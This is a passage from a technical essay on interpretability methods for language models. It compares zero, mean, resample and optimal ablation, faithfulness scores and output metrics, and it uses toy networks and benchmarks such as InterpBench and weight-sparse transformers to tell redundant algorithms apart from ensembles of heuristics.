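The size of the reference set also matters. The original test of the IOI circuit used about seven reference sentences per template. As Miller and colleagues used more, the circuit's score rose steadily. This is probably because an average over seven sentences still depends on the particular names in them, and this dependence weakens as the set grows.

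### The luck of the donor

Resample ablation doesn't require a mean activation, but its result depends on which donor the researcher draws. McGrath and colleagues therefore averaged over 15 donor prompts when they ablated layers in Chinchilla 7B. They concluded that resample ablation removes a layer's contribution if the sample is reasonably large.

Averaging over 15 donors reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. If each donor in the toy example is equally likely to carry a signal of +1 or −1, the average over 15 donors will typically differ from zero by about 0.26. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of donors, so with 100 donors it would be about 0.1.

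Resample ablation would give a different result from mean ablation even with unlimited donors. In the toy example, the donors' values average exactly 10, yet the network scores 50% with donors and 100% with the mean. Mean ablation gives later components one neutral value, while resample ablation gives them a definite, often wrong, signal each time and averages the results afterwards.

The difference is larger when researchers choose donors with a different answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it got about 33% right, as it would by guessing among the three sports. When they replaced everything with activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, it got 0% right, because it named the other athlete's sport. The circuit also scored 0% when they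 replaced everything outside it with those activations.

A score below chance suggests that the replacement has inserted a wrong answer, because a model that has only lost information should do about as well as guessing. The researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found every component involved, so the 0% score does not refute them.

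### Standard ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacements on one scale. Their dose, $\lambda$, measures how much of a component's signal remains when a researcher sets its activation to $v$:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

As before, $m$ is the average of the activations on a prompt and its partner, and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the prompt's. A dose of 1 preserves the signal, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it.

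Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -2$. Replacing the true statement's activation with the mean of the two, 2, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with the partner's value, 1, gives a dose of −1, and replacing it with zero gives −2. Replacing it with the activation of a donor that also happens to be 3 gives a dose of 1, so this ablation leaves the signal unchanged.

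Under the affine law, a later component with a slope of −1 contributes $1 - \lambda$ more when the dose falls from 1 to $\lambda$, and a researcher would record the increase as self-repair. On the false statement, where $\Delta$ is +2, the same replacement has the opposite dose:

| New activation | Dose, true statement | Apparent repair | Dose, false statement | Apparent repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
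| 2 (mean) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (zero) | −2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The same later component therefore appears to repair between 0 and 3 logits on the true statement, depending on the replacement. The 3-logit figure is probably too high, because Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only between −1 and 1, and most responses level off below −1.

In every row, the two repairs add up to 2, because a fixed replacement gives the two statements equal and opposite doses. As Ahmad and colleagues note, a fixed replacement can remove the signal on both statements, as the mean does here, but it can't reverse it on both. Reversing both requires a different replacement for each prompt, as in their graded swap. They fitted their slopes using that swap, so the table shows what the law would predict if it also held for each statement under a fixed replacement.

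The head that writes 10 plus or minus 1 shows how extreme zero ablation can be. Its activation is 11 on a "Mary" sentence and 9 on the "John" partner, so zeroing gives a dose of −10. The law does not reliably predict how later components would react to such a dose.

Mean ablation is neutral on average only if the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements. If 80% of the set is true, the average dose on true statements is 0.6, which leaves much of the signal in place. Individual doses can also be far from the average. Suppose the activation is 2.1 on one statement and 1.9 on its partner, and the reference set's mean is 2.5. The dose for the first statement is then 5, so the ablation makes the signal five times stronger instead of removing it. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude under mean ablation.

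With resample ablation and a balanced set of donors, the dose is close to a coin flip between 1 and −1, which has a variance of 1. Ahmad and colleagues measured variances between 1.35 and 2.48. Their account suggests that much of the apparently random variation in self-repair may come from doses that researchers did not know they were giving. They tested this scale mainly on one true-or-false task, so it may not explain the variation on ordinary text, where a prompt has no obvious partner.

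Ahmad and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which found that swapping activations on the IOI task creates interactions between components. These interactions grew in proportion to the distance between the old and new activations. This also suggests that researchers should report how far a replacement activation is from the original.

### Optimal ablation

A replacement can do harm by removing useful information, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion, or by inserting misleading information, which it calls spoofing. Spoofing can make a network treat the prompt as a different one, as when the sports model named the sport of the wrong athlete. It can also give later components a combination of signals that did not occur in training, so their outputs may make little sense.

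To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's prediction on prompt $X$, and $M_A(X, a)$ is its prediction with component $A$ set to $a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the task's prompts. In practice, the researchers start from the component's mean and adjust the constant $a$ by gradient descent, the same method used to train a network's weights.

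The best constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about which prompt the network is processing. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they do at least as much damage as the best one. Resample ablation uses a random value unrelated to the prompt. Its average damage is an average of the damage done by different constants, so it is also at least as large as the best constant's.

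Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP layers, using the IOI task. The table below includes counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with the output it produces when the names in the sentence are changed. This is a partial ablation, because the new value still depends on the original prompt and may carry useful information about it.

| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
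|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, zero ablation therefore did about nine times as much damage as ablation with the best constant, and mean ablation did about three times as much. The methods also ranked components differently, so dividing every result by the same number would not correct for the choice of method.

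Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage to spoofing because their definition of deletion counts only information that differs between prompts. The constant 10 in the toy example is the same for every prompt, so by their definition the collapse under zero ablation is spoofing. A researcher studying how the network comes to produce a name at all would count the constant as part of the answer, but optimal ablation would restore it.

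Optimal ablation also doesn't remove self-repair. The search picks the constant that gives the best final result after all later components have responded, so it may favour values that the rest of the network compensates for well. A small loss shows that the network can perform the task without that component's information, but other components might have supplied the same information all along or started to do so only after the ablation.

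The choice of replacement also matters for whole circuits. Li and Janson took circuits of 1,000 connections for the IOI task, ablated everything outside them, and measured how far the circuits' predictions were from the full model's. The gap under optimal ablation was 32% smaller than under counterfactual ablation, 62% smaller than under mean ablation and 88% smaller than under resample ablation.

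They also compared the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand with the best circuits from an automated search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap 29% smaller than the hand-made one's. Under the other methods, automated searches found smaller circuits with gaps 84% to 85% below the hand-made one's. The hand-made circuit therefore looks nearly as good as possible for its size under optimal ablation, but poor under the other methods.

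Li and Janson take this as a point in favour of optimal ablation, because the hand-made circuit came from a detailed study of what each head does. However, optimal ablation fits a separate constant for each component with ablated connections, which adds many adjustable parameters. These constants carry no information about which name is right, but they may help the circuit in other ways, for example by making names in general more likely.

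### How much a faithfulness score can move

In Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test, the IOI circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower (statistically significant for heads but not for connections) |
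| Ablate at every token position, ignoring those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The test that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, which suggests that the circuit leaves out components that normally weaken that preference.

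The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's result by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, while the circuit has 3 and 0.5. The circuit's total of 3.5 is 85% of the full model's 4.1. If a researcher instead calculates a percentage for each sentence, the results are 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores.

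The scores also varied widely between sentences, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but match it poorly on many sentences.

The choice of ablation also matters outside the IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that completes Python documentation in a small, four-layer model. When they ablated connections, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Its discoverers had tested whole heads with resample ablation, and might have trusted the circuit more, or less, if they had chosen differently.

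### Noise in the input

Another way to remove information is to add random noise to the model's encoding of certain words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with swapping the words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The paper uses denoising, which shows what a component can restore to a corrupted run, not what happens when a researcher removes that component.

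In one test, groups of MLP layers in GPT-2 XL were restored while the model recalled facts. When noise was used to corrupt the input, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which would suggest that the model looks up facts there. When words were swapped instead, the peak was much less clear. Across the group sizes tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On arithmetic in GPT-J, however, swapping words sometimes gave the clearer result.

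Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. On ordinary IOI sentences, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers swapped the repeated name for the other one, the heads still attended to the right answer, which was now the other name. With noise, they attended to the two names almost equally, 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other.

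Restoring the heads that steer the name movers' attention recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made head 0.10 look harmful, although it normally helps by detecting the repeated name. Someone who relied on noise might therefore assign a head the wrong role.

Li and Janson repeated the fact-recall experiment in GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of noise. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore made importance look more evenly spread, which a researcher could mistake for many components each contributing a little.

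### The size of the component

Larger ablations usually do more damage, often disproportionately more. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed the IOI task well after they mean-ablated any one MLP layer except the first. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first together, the model could no longer do the task. Single-layer ablations alone would therefore have made the later MLPs look dispensable.

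Zhang and Nanda measured a similar effect when restoring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL. They restored several neighbouring layers at once, then compared the peak effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone:

| Layers restored together | Peak, compared with the sum of single layers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.59 times |

The layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can perform alone, or restoring them together may stop corrupted information from passing between them. In either case, we can infer little about any particular layer from the group's effect. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and trying groups only if the single-layer effects are small.

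The size of an ablation also includes how many later components receive the new value. Ablating a whole head sends the new value to every later component that reads the head's output, while ablating one connection sends it to only one. A head may help with the task through one connection and do unrelated work through another, so ablating the whole head can cause damage unrelated to the circuit. Miller and colleagues advise ablating connections to test a circuit that is defined by connections.

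### The output metric

The choice of score can change the result even when the replacement and the component stay the same. Probabilities can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI sentences by swapping the repeated name, the original answer's probability fell to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03.

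The researchers counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall in probability of about 0.027. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowered the probability by only 0.022, so it went undetected. Unlike probability, the logit difference has no lower limit, and it detected both negative name movers. When they used three unrelated names instead, the original answer's probability started at only 0.0005, and the probability metric missed both heads.

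The metric also affects where a model appears to recall facts. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name and divided them by the effects at the middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Swapping words and measuring probability makes the last token seem more than four times as important as the middle tokens, but adding noise and measuring the logit difference makes it seem less important than the middle tokens.

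Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, which are not part of the mechanism for selecting between the names. For the same reason, the difference can stay the same when an ablation seriously damages the model's predictions. If an ablation makes the model produce a verb instead of a name, both names' logits might fall by the same amount. Comparing the whole distribution of predictions before and after the ablation would reveal this failure.

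### Matching the method to the question

Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement value partly defines the task, so no method is right for every purpose. To find the mechanism that decides to output a name, they recommend zero ablation. To find the mechanism that chooses the right name once the model is set to output one, they recommend mean ablation. The other results suggest similar matches:

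| Question | Suitable replacement | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network need anything this component writes, including constants? | Zero | Freeze the final rescaling factor |
| Does it need the information that varies within a task? | Mean | Choose a reference set that lacks the information to be removed |
| Does this component carry one particular fact, such as which name is right? | Its output on a matched prompt that differs only in that fact | Check for scores below chance |
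| How does it behave with typical but unrelated values? | Resample | Use many donors and report the spread |
| How well can the network do without this component's information? | Optimal constant | Fit the constant on some prompts and test it on others |
| How do later components respond as a signal weakens? | Graded doses | Stay between −1 and 1 |

A researcher who wants to infer a network's structure from a collapse in performance should try at least two of these ablations. If zeroing a head ruins performance and mean ablation hardly affects it, the network probably depends on a constant that the head supplies, and the collapse is weak evidence about how the network distinguishes prompts. If mean ablation does little damage but resampling from a prompt with the opposite answer does a lot, the inserted wrong answer probably explains most of the harm. A collapse under all of them is better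 evidence that the network needs the component, though the component could be either a step in one algorithm or a shared input to many heuristics.

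## Tests that can separate a redundant algorithm from a set of heuristics

Toy networks B and C show what to look for when a test removes several components together. B has two copies of a three-step chain. C has six rules and 15 equally common types of input, and each type needs a different pair of rules.

### Removing components at random

After two random removals, both networks average 40% accuracy. B still works after six of the 15 possible pairs of removals, those that take both steps from the same copy. C's inputs need 15 different pairs of rules, and the four rules left after any two removals make six of those pairs.

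With three components removed, B survives only if the researcher happened to take the whole of one copy. That is true of two of the 20 possible triples, or 10%. C has three rules left, which make three pairs, so it answers 20% of its inputs. For $k$ removals, with $k$ at least 1, the average accuracies are

$$\text{B: } \frac{2\binom{3}{k}}{\binom{6}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{C: } \frac{\binom{6-k}{2}}{\binom{6}{2}}$$

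where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ things from $n$.

| Components removed | Possible sets | B, average | B, set by set | C, average | C, set by set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 100% | Always 100% | 67% | Always 67% |
| 2 | 15 | 40% | 100% for 6 sets, 0% for 9 | 40% | Always 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 10% | 100% for 2 sets, 0% for 18 | 20% | Always 20% |
| 4 | 15 | 0% | Always 0% | 7% | Always 7% |

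The full curve doesn't in general separate an algorithm from an ensemble, even though the averages here match at two removals and differ elsewhere. A hypothetical network D also has six rules. It has ten input types, one for each way of dividing the rules into two groups of three, and it answers an input correctly if either group for that type is intact.

On any one input type, D behaves exactly as B does, so its average accuracy is also 100%, 40%, 10% and 0% after one, two, three and four removals. But the groups change from one input type to the next, so removing any pair of rules leaves exactly four of the ten types correct. An investigator could not tell B from D using the average curve, even if it were measured perfectly, but could do so after a few removals by looking at the results for each set separately.

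### A grid of removals and inputs

Seeing this difference requires a grid with one row for each set of removed components and one column for each input. With pairs removed, six rows of B's grid are entirely correct and nine are entirely wrong, while every row of C's grid has six correct answers and nine wrong ones.

One test is to measure how much accuracy varies from row to row. For pairs, the standard deviation is 49 percentage points in B and zero in C. C has no spread only because its rules were designed to be equally useful. In an ensemble where one rule served half the inputs, removals that included it would do much more damage than others. If the rules also shared one component that supplied their input, any removal that included it would produce a whole row of failures. A large spread between removals is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm by itself.

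A more informative test is whether the same removals cause failures on different inputs. In B, any two inputs succeed or fail together, so their correlation across rows is 1. In C, the correlation is 0.17 for two input types that share a rule and −0.39 for two that don't. The second is negative because a removal that hits one type's rules has fewer chances to hit the other's. In a trained network, calculating these correlations from logit differences would be better, since an answer can lose most of its lead and still count as correct.

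Even selective failures don't prove that a network uses separate rules. In modular addition, a neuron at a single frequency supports some sums far more than others, although the network applies one procedure to all of them. Selective failures are better evidence when they fall on groups of inputs the researcher predicted, as in the prompt-specific knockouts in Llama3-8B.

### Why the sign of an interaction is not enough

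In B, removing a step from either copy alone does no harm, but removing one from both causes total failure, so the interaction (the joint loss minus the separate losses) is 100 points. A positive interaction indicates that the components can stand in for each other, but not that they belong to an algorithm.

To see this, change C so that either of an input's two rules is enough. The table gives losses in percentage points of accuracy:

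| Network | Removed | Separate losses | Joint loss | Interaction | Inputs with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any two steps | 100 and 100 | 100 | −100 | All |
| B | One step from each copy | 0 and 0 | 100 | +100 | All |
| C, both rules needed | Any two rules | 33 and 33 | 60 | −7 | One type in 15 |
| C, either rule enough | Any two rules | 0 and 0 | 7 | +7 | One type in 15 |

The interaction is positive for one algorithm and negative for the other, and the same is true of the two ensembles. In the altered C, as in B, the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses, but only because one input type relied on both missing rules. On that type, the interaction is as large as any in B. The altered C and B differ in how many inputs show the interaction.

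Coverage is also an imperfect guide, because an ensemble whose rules overlap heavily can produce nearly the same pattern as a duplicated algorithm, and no obvious threshold separates the two. In network D, for example, removing any two rules gives an interaction of 60 points, spread over six of the ten input types.

Interactions between components also affect experiments that change only one component. In activation patching, researchers swap a component's output and attribute the change in behaviour to that component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual estimate also includes interaction terms, which depend on the states of other components. As a result, components in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit whose importance depended on others looked unimportant or had inflated scores. Changing the formula or the size of the components did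 not reliably solve the problem.

Ahmad and colleagues found an interaction in their experiments on true-or-false statements. In three of the four models, a pair of neurons carried most of the signal for the verdict. When the researchers slightly weakened the signal in both neurons, later components responded by more than the sum of their responses to weakening each alone. The researchers explain that when they changed only one neuron, the other still carried part of the signal. This is passive redundancy between two neurons, and it doesn't show whether the verdict comes from one procedure or many associations.

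### A procedure for a trained network

A researcher could combine the existing methods as follows:

1. Measure each component's direct and total effects. A large direct effect with a small total effect rules out the possibility that the component wrote nothing relevant. This takes about one extra run per component.
2. Repeat the ablation with the final normalisation held at its intact values, then also freeze the later components, one group at a time. If freezing a group increases the loss, that group was compensating. Each group adds another run.
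3. Remove the main components and the suspected backups together, then search what is left for further backups. This rules out the spares that the search can find. The cost depends on how many combinations the researcher tries.
4. Repeat the removals with at least two replacement values, to rule out a collapse caused only by a missing constant or an inserted wrong answer. Four values quadruple the number of runs.
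5. Repeat them on control groups of components that cause similar damage. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Each control group needs as many runs as the original.
6. Save the result for every input under every removal, so that an average can't hide a split between inputs. This needs almost no extra computing, but the researcher has to sort the inputs into types before seeing the damage.

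Ahmad and colleagues point out that the first step, reading a component's direct effect from the logits, becomes less accurate further from the output. They suggest that this is why every compensating component found before their study was in a late layer. Finding no compensation in the early layers with this step therefore does not show that there is none.

Freezing also needs care, because a large loss can have several causes. In their IOI experiments, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze different sets of eight heads. Freezing the known backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57, freezing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, and freezing the heads whose activity most closely followed that of the name movers lowered it by 1.97. But when the last set was ablated along with the name movers, the result was further from that of ablating the known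 backups than the result of ablating random heads was (an average distance of 1.79, compared with 1.24). The heads in that set evidently contribute to the task, but in a different way from the backups.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the search in the third step. The researchers found a circuit for the concept of animacy in each model, deleted the smallest version that reached a faithfulness score of 0.85, and ran the same search on the remaining connections. They found no strong, compact backup, but they caution that there might still be a backup that requires a different search objective, different prompts or a much larger set of connections. A large ensemble of weak heuristics would be such a backup, so a failed search of this kind is not evidence for one structure over the other.

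The choice of replacement value sometimes matters little. Gong and colleagues' ranking of backup heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97 (where 1 is perfect) whether the ablation used zeros, means, resampled outputs or random values drawn to match each head's usual range. Ranking heads by single ablations scored lower and varied more, from 0.60 to 0.75. Swapping activations between matched prompts can miss whole steps. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding task in which both prompts of a pair use the same variable name. The swap leaves the name unchanged, so it can't detect the part of the circuit that copies the name.

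Gong and colleagues matched their control groups to the name movers in depth, in the size of the change in the model's output, and in the damage to the task. If they had matched only the damage, they could not have ruled out that deeper heads, or heads with larger outputs, always provoke such a response.

### How many removals are feasible

The number of possible removals grows very quickly. Gong and colleagues report that ablating every head of GPT-2 small once, on 48 prompts, took 2.9 seconds on a single graphics processor, and that the same scan of Llama-3.1-8B took three minutes. At those speeds, larger removals would take roughly as long as this:

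| Heads removed together | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 10,296 sets, 3.5 minutes | 523,776 sets, 26 hours |
| 3 | 487,344 sets, 2.7 hours | 178 million sets, 1 year |
| Any number | About $2 \times 10^{43}$ sets | About $2 \times 10^{308}$ sets |

Sampling pairs at random does not solve this, because most heads are not involved in the task. Suppose GPT-2 small contained network B, with each of its six steps in a separate head. Only nine of the 10,296 possible pairs would include one step from each copy, so a researcher would have to test more than a thousand random pairs, on average, to see one failure. Until then, the researcher would conclude that the network was robust.

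The first three steps of the procedure are therefore needed to shorten the list. The three name movers and eight known backups in the IOI circuit have 2,048 subsets, which would take about 40 seconds to test. Using four replacement values and adding 16 control groups of eleven heads would bring the total to about 139,000 runs, which would take three-quarters of an hour, not counting the search for suitable controls. Computing time is no obstacle to a complete grid for a circuit this small. The main weakness is the list of eleven heads, since the model still chose the right name on 71% of prompts when all of them were ablated.

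### Whether a spare runs the same procedure

Even a complete grid can't show that two pathways run the same algorithm. Suppose a lookup table with the right answer to every test input replaced the second chain in network B. If removing any of three parts of the table disabled it, the grid would be the same as before. The difference would appear only when the network received an input that isn't in the table.

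A researcher can disable each pathway in turn and test the other on unfamiliar inputs. If both pathways get the same inputs wrong in the same way, they probably run the same procedure. This test only works if the pathways can be disabled separately, and it can't distinguish two different procedures that are both correct on every input.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used an account of a model's mechanism to predict unfamiliar errors. They trained a small model on Python code and studied how it chooses between one and two brackets to close a list. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. If this is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it with only one bracket. An unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment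 should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two. Both inputs caused the predicted errors in the full model, and the first also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

These errors are good evidence for a single procedure, because one description predicted failures in opposite directions on inputs the researchers had not used to find it. A set of rules about particular list shapes could also fail on long lists, but its failures would have no particular reason to track the diluted average as closely as the observed errors did.

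In the same circuit, a second attention layer writes a signal very similar to the one that carries the average. To test whether this layer did anything different, Gao and colleagues replaced its contribution with a scaled and shifted copy of the earlier layer's. Zeroing the contribution had increased the model's loss on general code by 0.004, while substituting the copy increased it by 0.0007. Measured by loss, the earlier layer's signal could therefore replace over four-fifths of the second layer's contribution.

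This kind of substitution could usefully be added to the six steps, because two copies of one computation should be interchangeable after rescaling, while two heuristics that respond to different features should not be. The researchers warn that rescaling is a powerful intervention and can hide cases where a component does several jobs. They checked for this by measuring the loss on general code as well as on the bracket task.

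### A blind test on planted networks

All of these methods need testing on networks whose structure someone already knows. For a fair trial, one team would build networks with planted structures and a second team would classify them without seeing the labels. The set should include at least these kinds:

- one chain of necessary steps;
- several copies of a chain, all active at once;
- a chain with a backup that responds only when the chain fails;
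- separate rules with little overlap;
- separate rules with so much overlap that the network can lose any one of them;
- separate rules that depend on one shared input.

The networks should be equally accurate when intact and, as far as possible, lose similar amounts of accuracy when a single component is removed. Otherwise the second team could succeed by learning which structures the builders tended to make fragile. The trial also needs enough networks that a team is unlikely to succeed by guessing. If a coin toss decides whether each network contains an algorithm or an ensemble, a team that guesses will classify two out of two correctly a quarter of the time, but at least 15 out of 20 only about 2% of the time.

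Such a trial would also measure how often each structure declines gradually, giving the rates missing from Bayes' rule. These rates would apply only to networks like the planted ones, and a large language model might tend to learn arrangements that nobody thought to plant.

Gong and colleagues did part of this when they planted backups in synthetic models and varied how directly the backups' effects pointed towards the answer. Conditional co-ablation still found the backups when their effects pointed elsewhere, while a gradient-based method became less accurate. The researchers tested whether the methods could identify the backup component, but not whether the whole network was an algorithm or an ensemble.

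### Benchmarks with known circuits

No one appears to have published a blind comparison of planted algorithms and planted heuristics, although some of the tools exist. *Tracr* (2023) describes the compiler that Miller and colleagues used to get a transformer with a known algorithm. But most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, so it looks very different from a trained one.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to follow known programs. Their collection has 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training works like this:

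1. Assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer.
2. Pick a step and two inputs. Run the transformer on the first input, but give the component for that step the output it produces on the second.
3. Make the same swap in the program, and train the transformer to give the program's answer.
4. Swap the output of a component that has no assigned step, and penalise the transformer if its answer changes.

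The penalty in the last step is new. It proved necessary because networks trained without it could match the program under every swap in steps 2 and 3 even when other components also influenced the answer. Anyone who plants a structure in a network faces the same risk, since training can add working parts that the label doesn't cover.

InterpBench's networks are poor subjects for studying redundancy because their training discourages it. When a swap changes the program's answer, the transformer has to change its answer too, so a backup that restored the original answer would count as an error. This pushes the networks towards the structure of toy network A, which has one route to the answer.

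Researchers could adapt the method by building redundancy into the program. The program could run a calculation three times and take a majority vote, so that swapping one copy would make no difference but swapping two could change the answer. Two copies would not be enough, because swapping one would leave two conflicting answers and no way to choose between them. A second program could use a collection of narrow rules to give the same answers. Gupta and colleagues' training swaps one step at a time, so researchers building these networks would also have to train on joint swaps, or at least check them.

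So far, researchers have used InterpBench mainly to compare methods of finding circuits. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods, and ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, did clearly better than a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier tests on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a doubtful standard for such comparisons, because some heads outside the published circuit affect the answer more than some heads inside it.

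The benchmark offers a rare chance to compare replacement values on networks whose circuits are known. Ablating components outside the circuit had almost no effect when their outputs were replaced with resampled or average values. Replacing them with zeros made some seem essential, and in one network the median component outside the circuit changed the output on 75% of inputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the labelled circuits may not be entirely accurate, but the training penalty also allows components outside the circuit to contribute a constant, which only zeroing would remove. In a blind trial, an investigator who relied on zero ablation could mistake such constants for steps in an algorithm.

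All these networks are very small, and each performs a single task. A method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model, and even one that succeeds may fail there because components in a language model do many jobs at once.

### Models trained to be sparse

Gao and colleagues' models are a compromise between planted networks and ordinary ones. The researchers set more and more of the weights to zero during training, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many components.

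Researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices in Python code, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it with everything else fixed at its average value. These sets had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the sets found in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

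Ablating only the circuits, with the rest of each model intact, severely impaired performance on the tasks, so other components could not fully take over. One team could therefore read the procedure from the weights and predict the grid of failures before carrying out the ablations. A second team could try to infer the procedure from the grid alone. The label would come from the first team's interpretation and would be less certain than a planted one, but nobody would have designed the network to suit the test.

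Sparse training may remove the redundancy that makes ordinary models hard to interpret, although the spare layer in the bracket circuit shows that some remains. A method that does well on sparse models because they rarely have backups might do badly on models that often have them. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, so they will probably stay small.

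*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights have a recognisable purpose. It compares a sparse model with an ordinary one trained on the same collection of simple stories, and finds that many more weights can be explained in the sparse model. Matched pairs like this would also suit an ablation study, since the same removals could be tried on a model with few redundant parts and one with many.

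Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with linear maps that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark's type and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The two models therefore represent the type of quotation mark in related ways. Researchers would have to ablate both models to find out whether they also have the same number of routes to the answer.
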